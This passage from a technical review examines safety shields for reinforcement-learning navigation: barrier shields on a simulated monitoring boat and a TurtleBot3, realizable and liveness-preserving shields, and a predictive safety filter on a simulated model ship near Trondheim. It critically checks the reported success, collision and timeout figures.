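The 2025 paper compares three base policies, all trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Plain PPO received no information about collisions. Penalised PPO lost 0.01 of reward for each collision. Lagrangian PPO used constrained reinforcement learning with a cost limit of zero. Marzari and colleagues trained with 15 random seeds (runs that differ only in their random numbers) and evaluated the policies over 100 trajectories. The simulated water included drift, sensor noise and outside disturbances.

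Marzari later added two more algorithms. SAC (soft actor-critic) encourages the agent to keep its actions varied, and P3O is a version of PPO that penalises the policy for exceeding a cost limit.

| Base policy | Success, unshielded | Success, shielded | Collisions, unshielded | Collisions, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 84.2 ± 9.75% | 87.0 ± 12.72% | 11.22 ± 3.26% | 0% |
| Penalised PPO | 89.7 ± 5.19% | 96.7 ± 2.30% | 0.007 ± 0.005% | 0% |
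| Lagrangian PPO | 84.0 ± 5.65% | 94.0 ± 4.24% | 0.001 ± 0.002% | 0% |
| SAC | 88.4 ± 7.83% | 91.5 ± 3.67% | 11.6 ± 2.31% | 0% |
| P3O | 91.03 ± 2.13% | 95.67 ± 3.33% | 4.17 ± 0.3% | 0% |

For plain PPO, the shield cut the collision rate by 11.22 percentage points but raised the success rate by only 2.8. If every episode ends in success, a collision or a timeout, then timeouts rose from 4.6% to 13.0%, and on balance three-quarters of the prevented collisions became timeouts. The pattern was almost the same for SAC, where timeouts rose from zero to 8.5%.

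This subtraction may not be valid for plain PPO, because a collision did not end the episode in training. The thesis also lists a simulated indoor policy with 100% success and 14.99% collisions, so at least in that test a robot could hit something and still count as successful. If the boat's figures overlap in the same way, plain PPO had more than 4.6% timeouts before shielding, possibly as many as 15.8%, and fewer collisions became timeouts than the subtraction implies. The SAC figures for the unshielded boat add up to exactly 100%, which suggests no overlap there. In any case, 13% of the trips with shielded plain PPO ended with the boat afloat but short of its target, where someone would have to fetch it.

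The two smallest collision rates cannot be right as printed. A rate of 0.007% means one collision in about 14,000 episodes, and 0.001% means one in 100,000. Even if all 15 policies ran 100 episodes each, a single collision would give a rate of 0.067%. The figures may be fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, in which case the true rates are 0.7% and 0.1%. They could also be rates per time step. The same figures appear in both the overview and the thesis.

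If the reported collision rates are fractions, preventing collisions could have raised penalised PPO's success rate by at most 0.7 percentage points, but the shield raised it by 7.0. For Lagrangian PPO, preventing collisions could have added 0.1 points, but the success rate rose by 10.0. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore come from episodes in which the unshielded boat timed out. Timeouts fell from about 10% to 3.3% for penalised PPO and from about 16% to 6% for Lagrangian PPO.

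The shield can help a stuck boat that has stopped too close to an obstacle or to the centre of a mapped area. There h is negative, and the boat has to move away until it is back in the safe set. Its sensor readings then differ, and the policy may choose a better action. A boat that is motionless inside the safe set already meets the barrier condition, so the shield makes no correction. Marzari and colleagues did not separately test this explanation of how the shield helps, but it fits their finding that the agent moved at almost zero speed in some mapped areas, including some in open space with no obstacle in sight. They stress that the shield adds no navigation skill, so the policy still has to find the target once the boat is free.

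Whether the gains could be due to chance depends on how many policies were evaluated. If the spreads are standard deviations across 15 policies, the 2.8-point gain for plain PPO is only 0.7 standard errors, while the gains for penalised and Lagrangian PPO are about five. One entry in the thesis suggests that fewer policies were evaluated. For the simulated indoor robot, Lagrangian PPO has a success rate of 99.66 ± 0.47%, which is what three policies scoring 99, 100 and 100 would produce. With three policies per figure, the gains for penalised and Lagrangian PPO, of 7 and 10 points, would be only 2 to 2.5 standard errors. Marzari reports statistically significant improvements from tests over 100 runs. If those runs came from a few policies, the tests account for random variation in the choice of routes much better than for random variation in training.

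The choice of base policy affected success at least as much as the shield did. Penalised PPO without a shield reached the target in 89.7% of episodes, slightly more often than plain PPO with one, and it collided in under 1% of episodes if the reported collision figure is read as a fraction. Combining the penalty with a shield gave the best result. The −0.01 penalty was chosen by searching over several values, so another boat or reward would need its own search. In the overview, Marzari and colleagues also describe improving the base policy by starting some training episodes in situations where the agent has previously broken a safety rule. A shield can be added to a policy trained this way too.

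### The indoor robot, simulated and real

The second robot, a TurtleBot3, is a small wheeled robot common in research labs. It had to cross a cluttered room with stationary obstacles. In simulation, all five shielded policies reached the target every time without a collision. Four of the five base policies already succeeded in more than 99% of episodes, so the shield mainly prevented collisions and could raise their success rates only slightly. None of the simulated indoor trips timed out, possibly because a wheeled robot on a flat floor follows speed commands closely, as the barrier condition assumes.

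Marzari and colleagues then tested the three best Lagrangian PPO policies on a real TurtleBot3, averaging the results over ten trajectories. With the shield, success rose from 72.7% to 100%, and collisions fell from 24.9% to zero. Of the 27.3-point gain in success, 24.9 points came from runs that had previously ended in collisions and 2.4 from runs that had timed out. A collision usually left the real robot unable to continue, so preventing one also gave it a chance to finish.

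The thesis extends the physical test to all five algorithms and revises the figures for Lagrangian PPO. No shielded policy collided.

| Base policy | Collisions in simulation, unshielded | Collisions on the real robot, unshielded | Success on the real robot, unshielded | Success on the real robot, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 14.99% | 10.97% | 89.03% | 100% |
| Penalised PPO | 3.32% | 2.92% | 97.08% | 100% |
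| Lagrangian PPO | 0.47% | 16.93% | 73.07% | 98.73% |
| SAC | 8.13% | 24.99% | 75.01% | 100% |
| P3O | 0.2% | 8.57% | 91.43% | 100% |

Simulation poorly predicted how often the unshielded policies would collide on the real robot. P3O and Lagrangian PPO had the fewest collisions in the simulated room, at 0.2% and 0.47%. On the real robot they collided in 8.57% and 16.93% of trials, and penalised PPO became the safest of the five. The real course may have been harder than the simulated one, so the comparison isn't exact, but an engineer who picked the policy with the best simulated record would not have chosen the safest one for the real robot. With the shield, there were no collisions in either setting.

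The evidence from physical trials is limited, however. By the calculation in the previous section, ten collision-free trials are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 26%, and thirty with a rate as high as 9.5%. The success rates also don't look like simple counts. If three policies each drove ten routes, every success rate would be a multiple of 1/30. A single failure would give 96.7%, so 98.73% would be impossible. Either the robot made more runs than the description implies, or the percentages measure something other than completed episodes.

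The two versions of the Lagrangian PPO result also differ in how the unshielded robot failed. In the 2025 paper, nearly all of its failures were collisions. In the thesis, 10% of trials timed out without a collision or an arrival, and Marzari attributes the lower collision rate to a policy that gets stuck. Shielding cut the timeouts to 1.27%.

### What "guarantee" means here

Marzari and colleagues conclude that their method achieves "robust safety guarantees with zero violations of safety constraints". But the zero violations are a test result, which doesn't guarantee safety, and several parts of the method depend on human judgement or sampling.

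The first is the set of safety properties, the rules about which actions are forbidden for which readings. In the 2025 paper, the researchers define these by hand from collisions that occurred in training, so a dangerous situation that the agent never met produces no rule. Hand-written rules are easy to leave incomplete. Marchesini and colleagues wrote three for the boat in 2021:

- With an obstacle close on the left, go straight or turn right.
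- With an obstacle close on the right, go straight or turn left.
- With obstacles close on both sides, go straight.

None of the three rules covers an obstacle directly ahead, so a policy could obey them all and still hit a jetty. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can formally guarantee the boat's safety in every situation in changing water conditions, and presented the rules as a first benchmark for sensible decisions.

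A rule can also be too broad. Marzari notes that the method treats everything near a recorded collision as potentially dangerous, which can make the robot overcautious and send it on unnecessary detours.

Enumeration adds a different kind of uncertainty, because a box that Marzari and colleagues label safe can contain a small unsafe part. Their stated confidence applies to the map of the policy's choices, not to the boat's chance of finishing a trip without a collision.

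The barrier partly makes up for gaps in the map. In the thesis version, a laser reading of a nearby obstacle triggers a correction whether or not the robot is near a mapped area, so the shield can respond to a hazard that no rule anticipated. Marzari compared the mapped areas with dangerous areas found by simulating the robot's motion, and the two broadly agreed. But this doesn't show how much the map helps prevent collisions, because an ordinary obstacle-avoidance barrier could account for most of the collisions avoided. Running the same robot with the laser trigger alone would be a more informative test.

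The mathematics also has gaps. Marzari and colleagues argue that their safe set is valid for a barrier function because it is compact, meaning closed and bounded. But cutting a closed region out of a compact set doesn't generally leave a compact one. For example, if you remove the stretch from 0.4 to 0.6 from a line running from 0 to 1, the two remaining pieces lack their end points at 0.4 and 0.6. Adding the edges back would fix this technicality. More seriously, Marzari and colleagues don't show that the motors can always meet the barrier condition, and their optimisation doesn't limit the speeds requested.

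### The boat has yet to show these results on water

All the boat's collision and success figures come from simulation. The Verona simulator represents the water surface as a mesh of triangles and moves their corners to make waves, which takes little enough computation for long training runs. Corsi and colleagues, who later built a simulator with a more detailed model of liquids, consider it impractical to reproduce all the forces in water precisely in real time. The low-level controller in the 2025 study also relies on drag coefficients calculated with a simulator. The tests therefore don't show what happens when those coefficients are wrong for a real hull, or when weed catches in a propeller.

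In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues wrote that they were working on further tests of their algorithms in real-world contexts. In the group's 2025 overview, Marzari and colleagues stated the same aim and promised rigorous tests. The overview includes a picture of the boat on a real monitoring task, but no collision or success figures from that task. The thesis, signed in February 2026, adds algorithms and indoor trials, but its boat results are still simulated. No title through 2025 in Marzari's online list, *Publications*, refers to a trial of the shielded boat on water.

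Such a trial would also test the shield against hazards that its distance sensors may miss, such as a rock just below the surface. The group has begun work on navigation with limited depth sensing. In the overview, Marzari and colleagues report that a statistical model of the unseen surroundings recovered about 70% of the performance an agent loses when it cannot observe everything.

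## A navigation shield that turned collisions into timeouts

The barrier shield on the water-monitoring boat assumed, without proof, that the motors can always carry out some action that meets the safety condition. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, checked the equivalent assumption for their own shield before the robot moved. Their simulated robot crosses rooms without a map. Rules against collisions made every policy they tried collision-free, but the success rate of the well-trained ones stayed the same, because trips that would have ended in a collision timed out instead. Adding a rule against repeating the same move let the robot complete some of those trips.

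### A safe action in every state

A shield can replace a bad action only if a good one exists. If the safety rules conflict in some state, every action breaks at least one of them and the shield has nothing to offer. A set of rules is *realizable* if this can never happen. In the version that Kim and colleagues use, o is what the robot senses, h is the shield's memory of earlier steps, a is the action and φ stands for the rules:

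for every o and h, there is an a for which φ(a, o, h) is true.

Rules that look harmless can fail this test. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, give an example with whole numbers. At each step the surroundings choose x and the controller answers with y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x. Both rules are easy to obey until the surroundings choose 1 and then 2. The second y must then lie between 1 and 2, and no whole number does. (If fractions were allowed, the controller could answer 1.5 every time and never break a rule.)

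Rodríguez and colleagues use a solver to find such conflicts. It searches for a sequence of moves by the surroundings that defeats every possible reply, trying sequences of one step, then two, and so on. The engineer can also use the sequence it finds to see what is wrong with the rules. Rodríguez and colleagues say that unrealizable shields are common in practice.

The synthesis method of Alshiekh and colleagues produces only realizable shields, but it needs a finite number of states and actions. Kim and colleagues write their rules in an extension of temporal logic that can compare real numbers. A realizability check in this logic may run forever, because a rule can refer to the robot's previous position, which depends on the one before that, and so on. Kim and colleagues avoid this by using the robot's motion model to calculate the next position from the current position and action, so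 the rule refers to the next position instead of the previous one. They prove that the check always finishes for rules that can be rewritten this way. The proof assumes that the same command always moves the robot by the same amount, which is reasonable for a simulated robot on a flat floor but not for a boat in a current.

### The rules

Each episode places the robot, its target and some rectangular obstacles at random in a rectangular room. The robot knows its own position and heading and the target's coordinates. It also has a lidar, a laser scanner that here measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 23 directions around the robot. At every step the robot turns by some angle and then drives some distance forwards or backwards. The shield enforces three kinds of rule:

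- Do not turn right if any lidar reading is below the threshold for that beam. A matching rule covers left turns.
- Do not drive further than the nearest obstacle in the way.
- Do not repeat an action in a place where the robot has recently taken it.

Kim and colleagues compute the turning thresholds in advance from the largest turn the robot can make in one step, so the rule blocks even a slight right turn whenever the largest one might cause a collision.

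The driving rule takes more geometry. Suppose a beam reads l at an angle θ from the robot's left-right axis, measured after the turn. The robot is W wide, and its lidar sits a distance H behind its front edge. For a forward move of length a, the rule is

if l|cos θ| ≤ W/2, then a + H < l|sin θ|.

The first part tests whether the obstacle lies in the strip of floor the robot is about to cover, and the second makes sure the robot's front edge stops before reaching it. For example, a robot is 0.3 m wide with H = 0.1 m, and a beam 10 degrees off straight ahead reads 0.5 m. The obstacle is then 0.49 m ahead and 0.09 m to the side, which is within the robot's half-width of 0.15 m, so the robot must drive less than 0.49 − 0.1 = 0.39 m.

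The third rule deals with robots that get stuck. If the policy always responds to the same readings with the same action, and the shield always corrects it the same way, the robot can go back and forth in front of an obstacle until time runs out. The shield therefore keeps a list of recent positions, headings and actions, and blocks any action that would repeat an entry. Exact repeats are rare with continuous values, so the shield divides positions and actions into cells and treats all values in a cell as the same.

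### Five hundred episodes without a failure

The repeat rule makes realizability hard to judge by eye. Under the two collision rules alone, a robot that isn't yet touching anything can always obey them by standing still. The repeat rule removes that option, because standing still twice in the same place is a repeated action.

Kim and colleagues ran the shield for 500 episodes in each of nine settings and counted the episodes in which it found no permitted action.

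| Moves remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The realizability check rejected the setting with 30 cells and 100 remembered moves, although on this evidence an engineer would accept all three settings with 30 cells. The check probably rejected it because 100 remembered moves can block all 30 cells if the robot keeps returning to the same spot. Thirteen remembered moves can block at most 13 cells, and the check confirmed that the collision rules always leave at least one of the others available. Kim and colleagues used the setting with 30 cells and 13 remembered moves in their experiments, though their text gives the two numbers in reverse order, apparently by mistake.

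Five hundred episodes without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as one in 167 episodes. The robot may also never reach the state in which the longer memory fails, an objection that applies equally to counterexamples from network verifiers. But here the engineer can remove the problem by shortening a list, so there is little reason to argue about how likely it is.

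Realizability guarantees only that some action satisfies the rules. Whether the rules are enough to prevent a collision depends on the sensors and the motion model.

### What each rule did for the success rate

Kim and colleagues tested five policies, each with five random seeds and 100 runs per seed. Two are fully trained experts, two are moderate policies saved in the middle of training, and the fifth is Expert A without its lidar data, so it steers towards the target without detecting obstacles. The shield still receives the lidar data. The last column shows the results with an added optimiser, which picks the safe action whose turn is closest to the one the policy chose.

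| Policy | Collisions, no shield | Success, no shield | Success, collision rules | Success, repeat rule added | Success, closest action added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 3% | 87% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| Expert B | 3% | 88% | 87% | 90% | 90% |
| Moderate A | 1% | 77% | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| Moderate B | 4% | 85% | 85% | 87% | 87% |
| Expert A without lidar | 78% | 22% | 40% | 47% | 69% |

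The collision rules cut collisions to zero for all five policies, but success didn't improve for the four that could see. Expert A's timeouts rose from 10% to 13%, an increase equal to its former collision rate. Kim and colleagues saw the robot oscillating in front of obstacles in these runs. A simulated ship described later similarly got stuck among islands. Adding the repeat rule brought Expert A's timeouts back to 10%, and the optimiser lowered them to 8%, fewer than without a shield.

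These gains are small. With 500 runs per figure, Expert A's five points are about 2.6 standard errors, but the other three policies gained only two or three points each, which could be chance for any one of them. All four moved in the same direction, though, and their average gain of three points is about 2.7 standard errors. (Elsewhere the paper credits a trained policy with 98.1% success and 1.2% collisions, better than any policy in the table. The tests may have used harder rooms.)

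The policy without lidar shows most clearly how collisions became timeouts, because it never timed out without a shield. The collision rules cut its collision rate from 78% to zero, while its success rate rose by 18 percentage points and its timeout rate rose to 60%. The repeat rule reduced timeouts to 52%, and the optimiser reduced them to 30%.

The optimiser added 22 points for this policy and at most two for any other. This policy can't see obstacles, so it needs correcting far more often and the choice of correction matters more. Its proposed turn is also the only information about where the target is. An arbitrary safe action loses that information, while the safe action closest to the proposed turn keeps the robot roughly on course.

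With the full shield, the policy without lidar succeeded in 69% of its runs, while the worst of the other policies succeeded in 77% with no shield. The base policy therefore still matters. A low collision rate isn't enough to identify a good policy, because Moderate A had the fewest collisions of the five but timed out in 22% of its runs.

### Why a few collisions came back

With the repeat rule added, the policy without lidar collided in about 1% of runs, or roughly five in 500. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to gaps between the lidar beams and say more beams would prevent them.

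With 23 beams over a full circle, neighbouring beams are 15.7 degrees apart. At a distance of 1 m, that leaves a 27 cm gap, so a chair leg can fit between two beams undetected. The boxes in these rooms are larger, but their corners can still fall between beams. If a corner points straight at the robot, midway between two beams, the beams hit the sides of the box behind it, and a corner 30 cm away reads as about 35 cm. The driving rule then permits a move that ends in a collision.

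The same gaps existed under the collision rules alone, when the policy had no collisions, but the robot ended up stuck in 60% of those runs. The repeat rule made it try new moves close to obstacles, which probably gave the gaps more chances to cause collisions. If so, the earlier runs had no collisions partly because the robot was often stuck.

### Four agents that had never learned to avoid each other

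Kim and colleagues also tried a shield in Particle World, a simple simulation in which four agents cross to opposite sides of an open area and must keep a minimum distance apart. Without the shield, the success rate ranged from 53% to 66% across four models, and all the remaining episodes ended in a collision. With the shield, the success rate rose to between 93% and 97%, and collisions fell to zero.

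These policies had never been trained to avoid collisions, so the shield had far more to correct than it would with a competent policy. The trained Particle World policies that Corsi and colleagues verified reached their targets about as often without a shield.

With multiple agents, between 84% and 91% of prevented collisions became successes, compared with 23% for the navigation policy without lidar under its collision rules. This is probably because the obstacles differ. Another agent moves out of the way, so a short delay or slight swerve is enough, but a robot that waits in front of a wall will wait until the episode ends. The agents also know exactly where the others are, so they can't miss one in a gap between lidar beams.

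### Rules that demand progress

The repeat rule doesn't require the robot to make progress towards its goal. The robot can satisfy the rule by driving round the room in a loop of more than 13 steps, because each move has dropped off the list before the robot repeats it. The rule could also do harm around people, where it is often right to stand still until somebody has passed.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a finite recording can prove that a robot broke a safety rule, because the recording can end with the crash. "Eventually reach the target" is a liveness rule, and no finite recording can prove that a robot broke it, since the robot might still arrive later. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety rule, because a robot given 30 minutes has failed if it hasn't arrived by then. But to enforce the deadline, a shield must determine from every state whether the robot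 can still arrive in time, which requires the target's location and usually a map.

A weaker option is to keep arrival possible. The overview's example is a drone that must not drain its battery on the way. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) build shields of this type in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic in which the engineer lists assumptions about the surroundings and guarantees that the controller must keep as long as those assumptions hold. A guarantee can require an event to happen again and again. The shield blocks any action after which the surroundings could make a guarantee impossible to keep.

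One example from Georgescu and colleagues is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The engineer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. Georgescu and colleagues then add a requirement that high water must always be cleared eventually. This makes the rules unrealizable, because methane could linger forever and keep the pump off. The rules become realizable again with the further assumption that the methane repeatedly clears for at least two steps in a row, which is long enough to pump the water down.

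Their shield also rewrites its rules when an assumption fails. In tests where methane and high water occurred together, a fixed shield with both original guarantees failed in every episode. The adaptive shield changed the first guarantee to "run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane" and succeeded in every episode. But success meant complying with the rewritten rules, so the result is partly due to choosing a sensible rule to relax.

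The repair can sacrifice progress on the task. In the video game *Seaquest*, a submarine has to rescue divers without running out of oxygen. Once the oxygen fell to a certain level, Georgescu and colleagues made it run down twice as fast as the shield's model assumed. The adaptive shield kept the submarine supplied in every test, but in one logged repair, it dropped the requirement to rescue divers at two of the depths. The submarine still earned an average reward of 59, compared with 20 and 22 for submarines trained with two constrained methods, which also never ran out of oxygen.

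A shield that keeps arrival possible wouldn't have helped the robot that oscillates in front of a box. The robot could drive round the box at any moment, so arrival is always possible and the shield wouldn't intervene. Georgescu and colleagues state that their shield does not enforce progress.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that does. It works with policies that assign a probability to each action. Before the robot starts, an algorithm marks the actions that lead towards the goal. The shield counts how many times the robot has passed up such an action since it last took one, and adds γ times that count to the action's probability. A larger γ makes the shield favour these actions more strongly. The shield then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 and removes any action whose probability is at or below a set threshold.

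Suppose the policy gives the useful action a probability of 5% and the only alternative 95%, with γ = 0.1. After five missed chances, the useful action's weight is 0.05 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.55 out of a total of 1.5, so its probability is 37%. After 20 missed chances, its probability is 68%. With a threshold of 10%, the alternative is removed after 85 missed chances, and the robot has to take the useful action.

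Anand and colleagues tested this on 383 random grids, where a robot had learned to collect rewards and the shield made it visit another area as well. A larger γ produced more visits and less reward, and reward fell more when the two areas were far apart. They also applied the shield to a simulated lunar lander whose policy landed safely but not always on the pad, so a safety shield would have had nothing to correct. The progress shield steered the lander to the pad, although they illustrate this with recordings and give no success rate.

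To mark the useful actions, the algorithm needs a finite graph that includes the goal and shows which states lead to which. For the lander, Anand and colleagues made the continuous space finite by dividing it into a grid. The robot that Kim and colleagues tested has no map to build such a graph from, but a rule against repeating moves needs only a record of where the robot has just been.

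## A predictive safety filter on a simulated ship in Norwegian waters

The simulated robot in the previous section could stop between moves, so its shield only had to check the next move. A ship keeps moving after its propeller stops, and a command that looks harmless can make a collision unavoidable several seconds later. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (Vaaler, Husa and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a predictive safety filter to a simulated model ship. The filter plans 25 seconds ahead before a command reaches the ship. In 300 test episodes with randomly generated obstacles, the shielded ship completed every route without a collision. In another 300 episodes, built from Norwegian terrain and recorded ship traffic, it collided three times and sometimes got stuck among islands.

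### A ship that takes half a minute to stop

CyberShip II is a 1:70 scale model of a supply ship and weighs 23.8 kg. Vaaler and colleagues, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), simulated it using mass and drag coefficients from earlier experiments. The simulated ship has up to 2 newtons of forward thrust but only 0.2 newtons in reverse. It can turn, but it can't push itself sideways. By these figures, its top speed is about 0.58 m/s, and stopping from that speed in still water takes about 29 seconds and 5 m, even in full reverse.

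A PPO policy steers the ship along a set path. Its inputs include the ship's position relative to the path and readings from a simulated lidar with 180 beams and a range of 150 m. The reward increases with speed along the path and decreases as the ship gets closer to obstacles. The policy is also penalised whenever the filter corrects a command, to discourage it from relying on the filter.

The simulator comes from earlier work at NTNU, where Meyer and Rasheed applied PPO to a vessel that had to avoid others under the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea (*COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). The 2023 filter checks distances and speeds but not those rules.

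### The problem the filter solves at every step

Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced this kind of shield in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). Before the CyberShip II study, *Modular Collision Avoidance Using Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) applied it to a small prototype ferry in simulations that used map data from Trondheim.

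On CyberShip II, the filter looks for 50 commands, u₀ to u₄₉, that minimise

‖u₀ − u_policy‖²

subject to these conditions:

- The plan starts from the ship's current position, heading and speed.
- It follows the ship's equations of motion for 50 steps of half a second, which makes 25 seconds.
- Every command stays within the limits of the thrusters, and every speed within set bounds.
- Every position is at least 5 m from any hazard.
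- At the end, the ship has an extra buffer d_f and is moving in a way that lets a simple holding controller keep it within d_f of that spot.

The objective function includes only the first command. The filter sends that command alone to the ship, then solves the problem again from the new position. The solver took less than 10 milliseconds on average.

The filter penalizes corrections to thrust more heavily than corrections to the turning moment. Changing the turning moment across its whole range carries the same penalty as changing the thrust by a tenth of its range. The filter therefore tends to steer the ship round a hazard instead of slowing it down, which keeps it moving towards its goal.

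Because the filter changes the policy's command as little as possible, it intervenes only at the last moment when a safe plan still exists. Vaaler and colleagues observed that the ship came very close to obstacles before the first correction. Intervening this late gives the policy more freedom but leaves little room for prediction errors.

The filter represents fixed obstacles as lidar points. It puts a circle of 8 m radius around each point and adds the 5 m, so the ship has to stay at least 13 m from anything the lidar detects. For another vessel, the filter uses a circle whose radius is the vessel's length and again adds 5 m. It moves this circle in a straight line at the vessel's current speed for the full 25 seconds.

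### Why a safe plan should always lead to another

Without the condition on the final state, a plan could be safe for 25 seconds and still end with the ship heading for a rock, too fast to stop in time.

With this condition, the guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the filter has a plan that meets every requirement. Half a second later, the remaining 24.5 seconds are still valid, and the holding controller can supply the missing half-second at the end. So a valid plan exists at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step.

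This argument requires the ship to move as the model predicts, other vessels to stay on their predicted courses, and the holding controller to work. Vaaler and colleagues calculated their controller for a simplified, linear version of the ship's equations. In the first version of *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, they expected any error from this simplification to be on the safe side. They no longer say this in the revised version, because the omitted drag terms don't always slow the ship's turning. They recommend checking the result against the full equations and tightening it until it holds for them.

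They also made the calculation around full speed ahead. A ship at full speed is constantly changing position, so it is hard to see how the same calculation keeps it within d_f of one spot. The paper gives no value for d_f.

### Soft constraints

If a gust pushes the ship to 12.9 m from a lidar point, every plan breaks the distance rule, because the rule applies to the current position as well as the planned ones. With strict constraints, the solver would find no solution and return no valid command while the ship is too close.

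Vaaler and colleagues avoided this by making the distance rule *soft*. For a lidar point, a soft rule has the form

distance ≥ 13 − s, with s ≥ 0,

where the cost includes a penalty that grows with s. At 12.9 m, the solver sets s to at least 0.1 and looks for a plan that keeps the total penalty low.

The filter can now always produce a command, but a command no longer means that a safe plan exists. The plan behind it may bring the ship closer to an obstacle than the safety distance allows or, in the worst case, pass through the obstacle. The induction above holds only while s is zero. A small violation isn't a collision, since the 13 m include plenty of open water, but the paper doesn't report the size of the penalty or how often the plans needed a positive s, and an operator would want a record of both.

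Predictive filters with soft constraints can have proven guarantees. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second, soft optimization problem with slightly tightened constraints and a barrier function at the end of the plan. They prove that this problem always has a solution and that applying the solution steers the system back towards states where the strict problem is solvable. Vaaler and colleagues give no such proof for their ship's filter.

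### Generated scenarios

Vaaler and colleagues trained one policy with the filter and another without it, each for a million time steps, and then ran 100 test episodes per case. Each route was 500 m long, which takes at least 14 minutes at top speed.

| What the ship met | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 fixed obstacles | 2% | 0% |
| 5 fixed obstacles and 5 moving ships | 4% | 0% |
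| The same, with currents and other disturbances | 5% | 0% |

The shielded ship also completed every route, so here the filter removed collisions without adding timeouts. A difference of two collisions to none could easily be chance, but across the three cases the unshielded ship had eleven collisions and the shielded ship had none, which is strong evidence that the filter prevented collisions. If the filter made no difference, the unshielded ship would have all eleven collisions in about one of every 2,200 experiments. With no collisions in 300 episodes, the 95% upper bound on the shielded ship's collision rate in scenarios like these is 1%.

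The comparison was uneven in two ways. The policies were trained separately, so part of the difference could come from what each one learned. In the cases with moving ships, the filter also received the velocities of nearby ships, which the unshielded policy never did. Vaaler and colleagues had given the filter each nearby ship's position, shape and velocity after it failed, with lidar alone, to prevent some collisions with moving ships during training. The collisions then stopped.

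Some of the filter's advantage may therefore come from better information instead of better planning. Testing an unshielded policy with the same data would separate the two effects. Vaaler and colleagues left that test for later because a larger input would probably lengthen training and could stop the policy from learning well. Only the case with fixed obstacles avoids this problem, and the filter made the smallest difference there.

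### Trondheim: fewer collisions and one long detour

The last test case put a simulated ship in what Vaaler and colleagues call a "real environment". The terrain came from the area around the Trondheim fjord, and the other vessels followed tracks recorded by AIS, the radio system through which ships broadcast their position and course. The researchers trained both policies for 2 million steps on generated scenarios with moving ships and disturbances, then ran each policy 100 times at three sites.

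At Trondheim, the ship had to cross the fjord while other vessels crossed its path. The unshielded policy collided in 17% of episodes and the shielded one in none. The shielded ship also reached the goal more often, so at least some episodes that would have ended in a collision ended at the goal instead.

It strayed much farther from its path on average, partly because of a single episode. The ship apparently tried to pass in front of a crossing vessel, failed, and travelled alongside it for several hundred metres. The filter's weights may have contributed. Slowing down would have let the other vessel pass, but at every step the filter penalized that more than a small turn away.

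The shielded ship also took longer. Vaaler and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the unshielded ship's collisions, which ended its episodes early. But they describe the measure as excluding every episode with a collision. If it does, early endings can't explain the difference, and either the filter delayed the ship or the unshielded average came mainly from easier crossings.

### Agdenes: a vessel that turned

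At Agdenes, the ship had to join two-way traffic in the narrow entrance to the fjord. The shielded ship collided once in 100 episodes, when a vessel crossing ahead at a safe distance turned to starboard, towards the ship. The filter had predicted a straight course. By the time the vessel turned, the two were too close for the ship's thrusters to move it out of the way.

A moderate turn of 30 degrees puts a vessel off its predicted position by about half the distance it travels after turning. Over 25 seconds, that error is 65 m at 5 m/s (about 10 knots) and 6.5 m at 0.5 m/s. Even the smaller error exceeds the 5 m that the filter adds for safety. Vaaler and colleagues don't say whether they slowed the recorded vessels to suit a model with a top speed of 0.58 m/s. If they didn't, a vessel at 10 knots would cover 125 m in the time the model covers 14 m, and late evasion would often fail.

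The recorded vessels also don't react to the simulated ship. A real crew might have seen it and held their course, so the test may be harder than reality in this respect. But the recordings are evidence of how vessels manoeuvre near a fjord entrance, and a shield would be of little use there if it worked only when other vessels went straight.

Better predictions of other ships' movements are available. *Multi-Ship Control and Collision Avoidance Using MPC and RBF-Based Trajectory Predictions* (Papadimitrakis, Stogiannos and colleagues, 2021) trained models on AIS data to predict the paths of other ships. The planner in *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) predicts how the other vessel will respond. When two vessels meet head-on, each vessel's planner plans half of the avoiding manoeuvre and predicts that the other vessel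 will make the rest. When their paths cross, the planner on the vessel that must give way predicts that the other will hold its course, as the COLREGs require. Ten head-on and ten crossing encounters all ended without a collision.

Twenty encounters without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%. Both vessels also ran the same planner, so each vessel's predictions about the other were much more likely to be right. The vessel at Agdenes was following its recorded course, and the paper does not explain why it turned.

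### Sørbuøya: islands and safety margins

The route at Sørbuøya runs through hundreds of small islands. The shielded ship collided far less often than the unshielded one, but it still collided twice in 100 episodes. In some others, it stopped making progress and never reached the goal.

Vaaler and colleagues describe how the ship got stuck among small islands, where every move towards the goal may break the distance rule. If the ways left and right are also blocked, the ship has to turn back and move away from the goal for a while. Such dead ends were rare in training, so the policy probably hadn't learned to do this. The filter can't plan the detour either, because its plans don't include the goal and cover only about 14 m at top speed.

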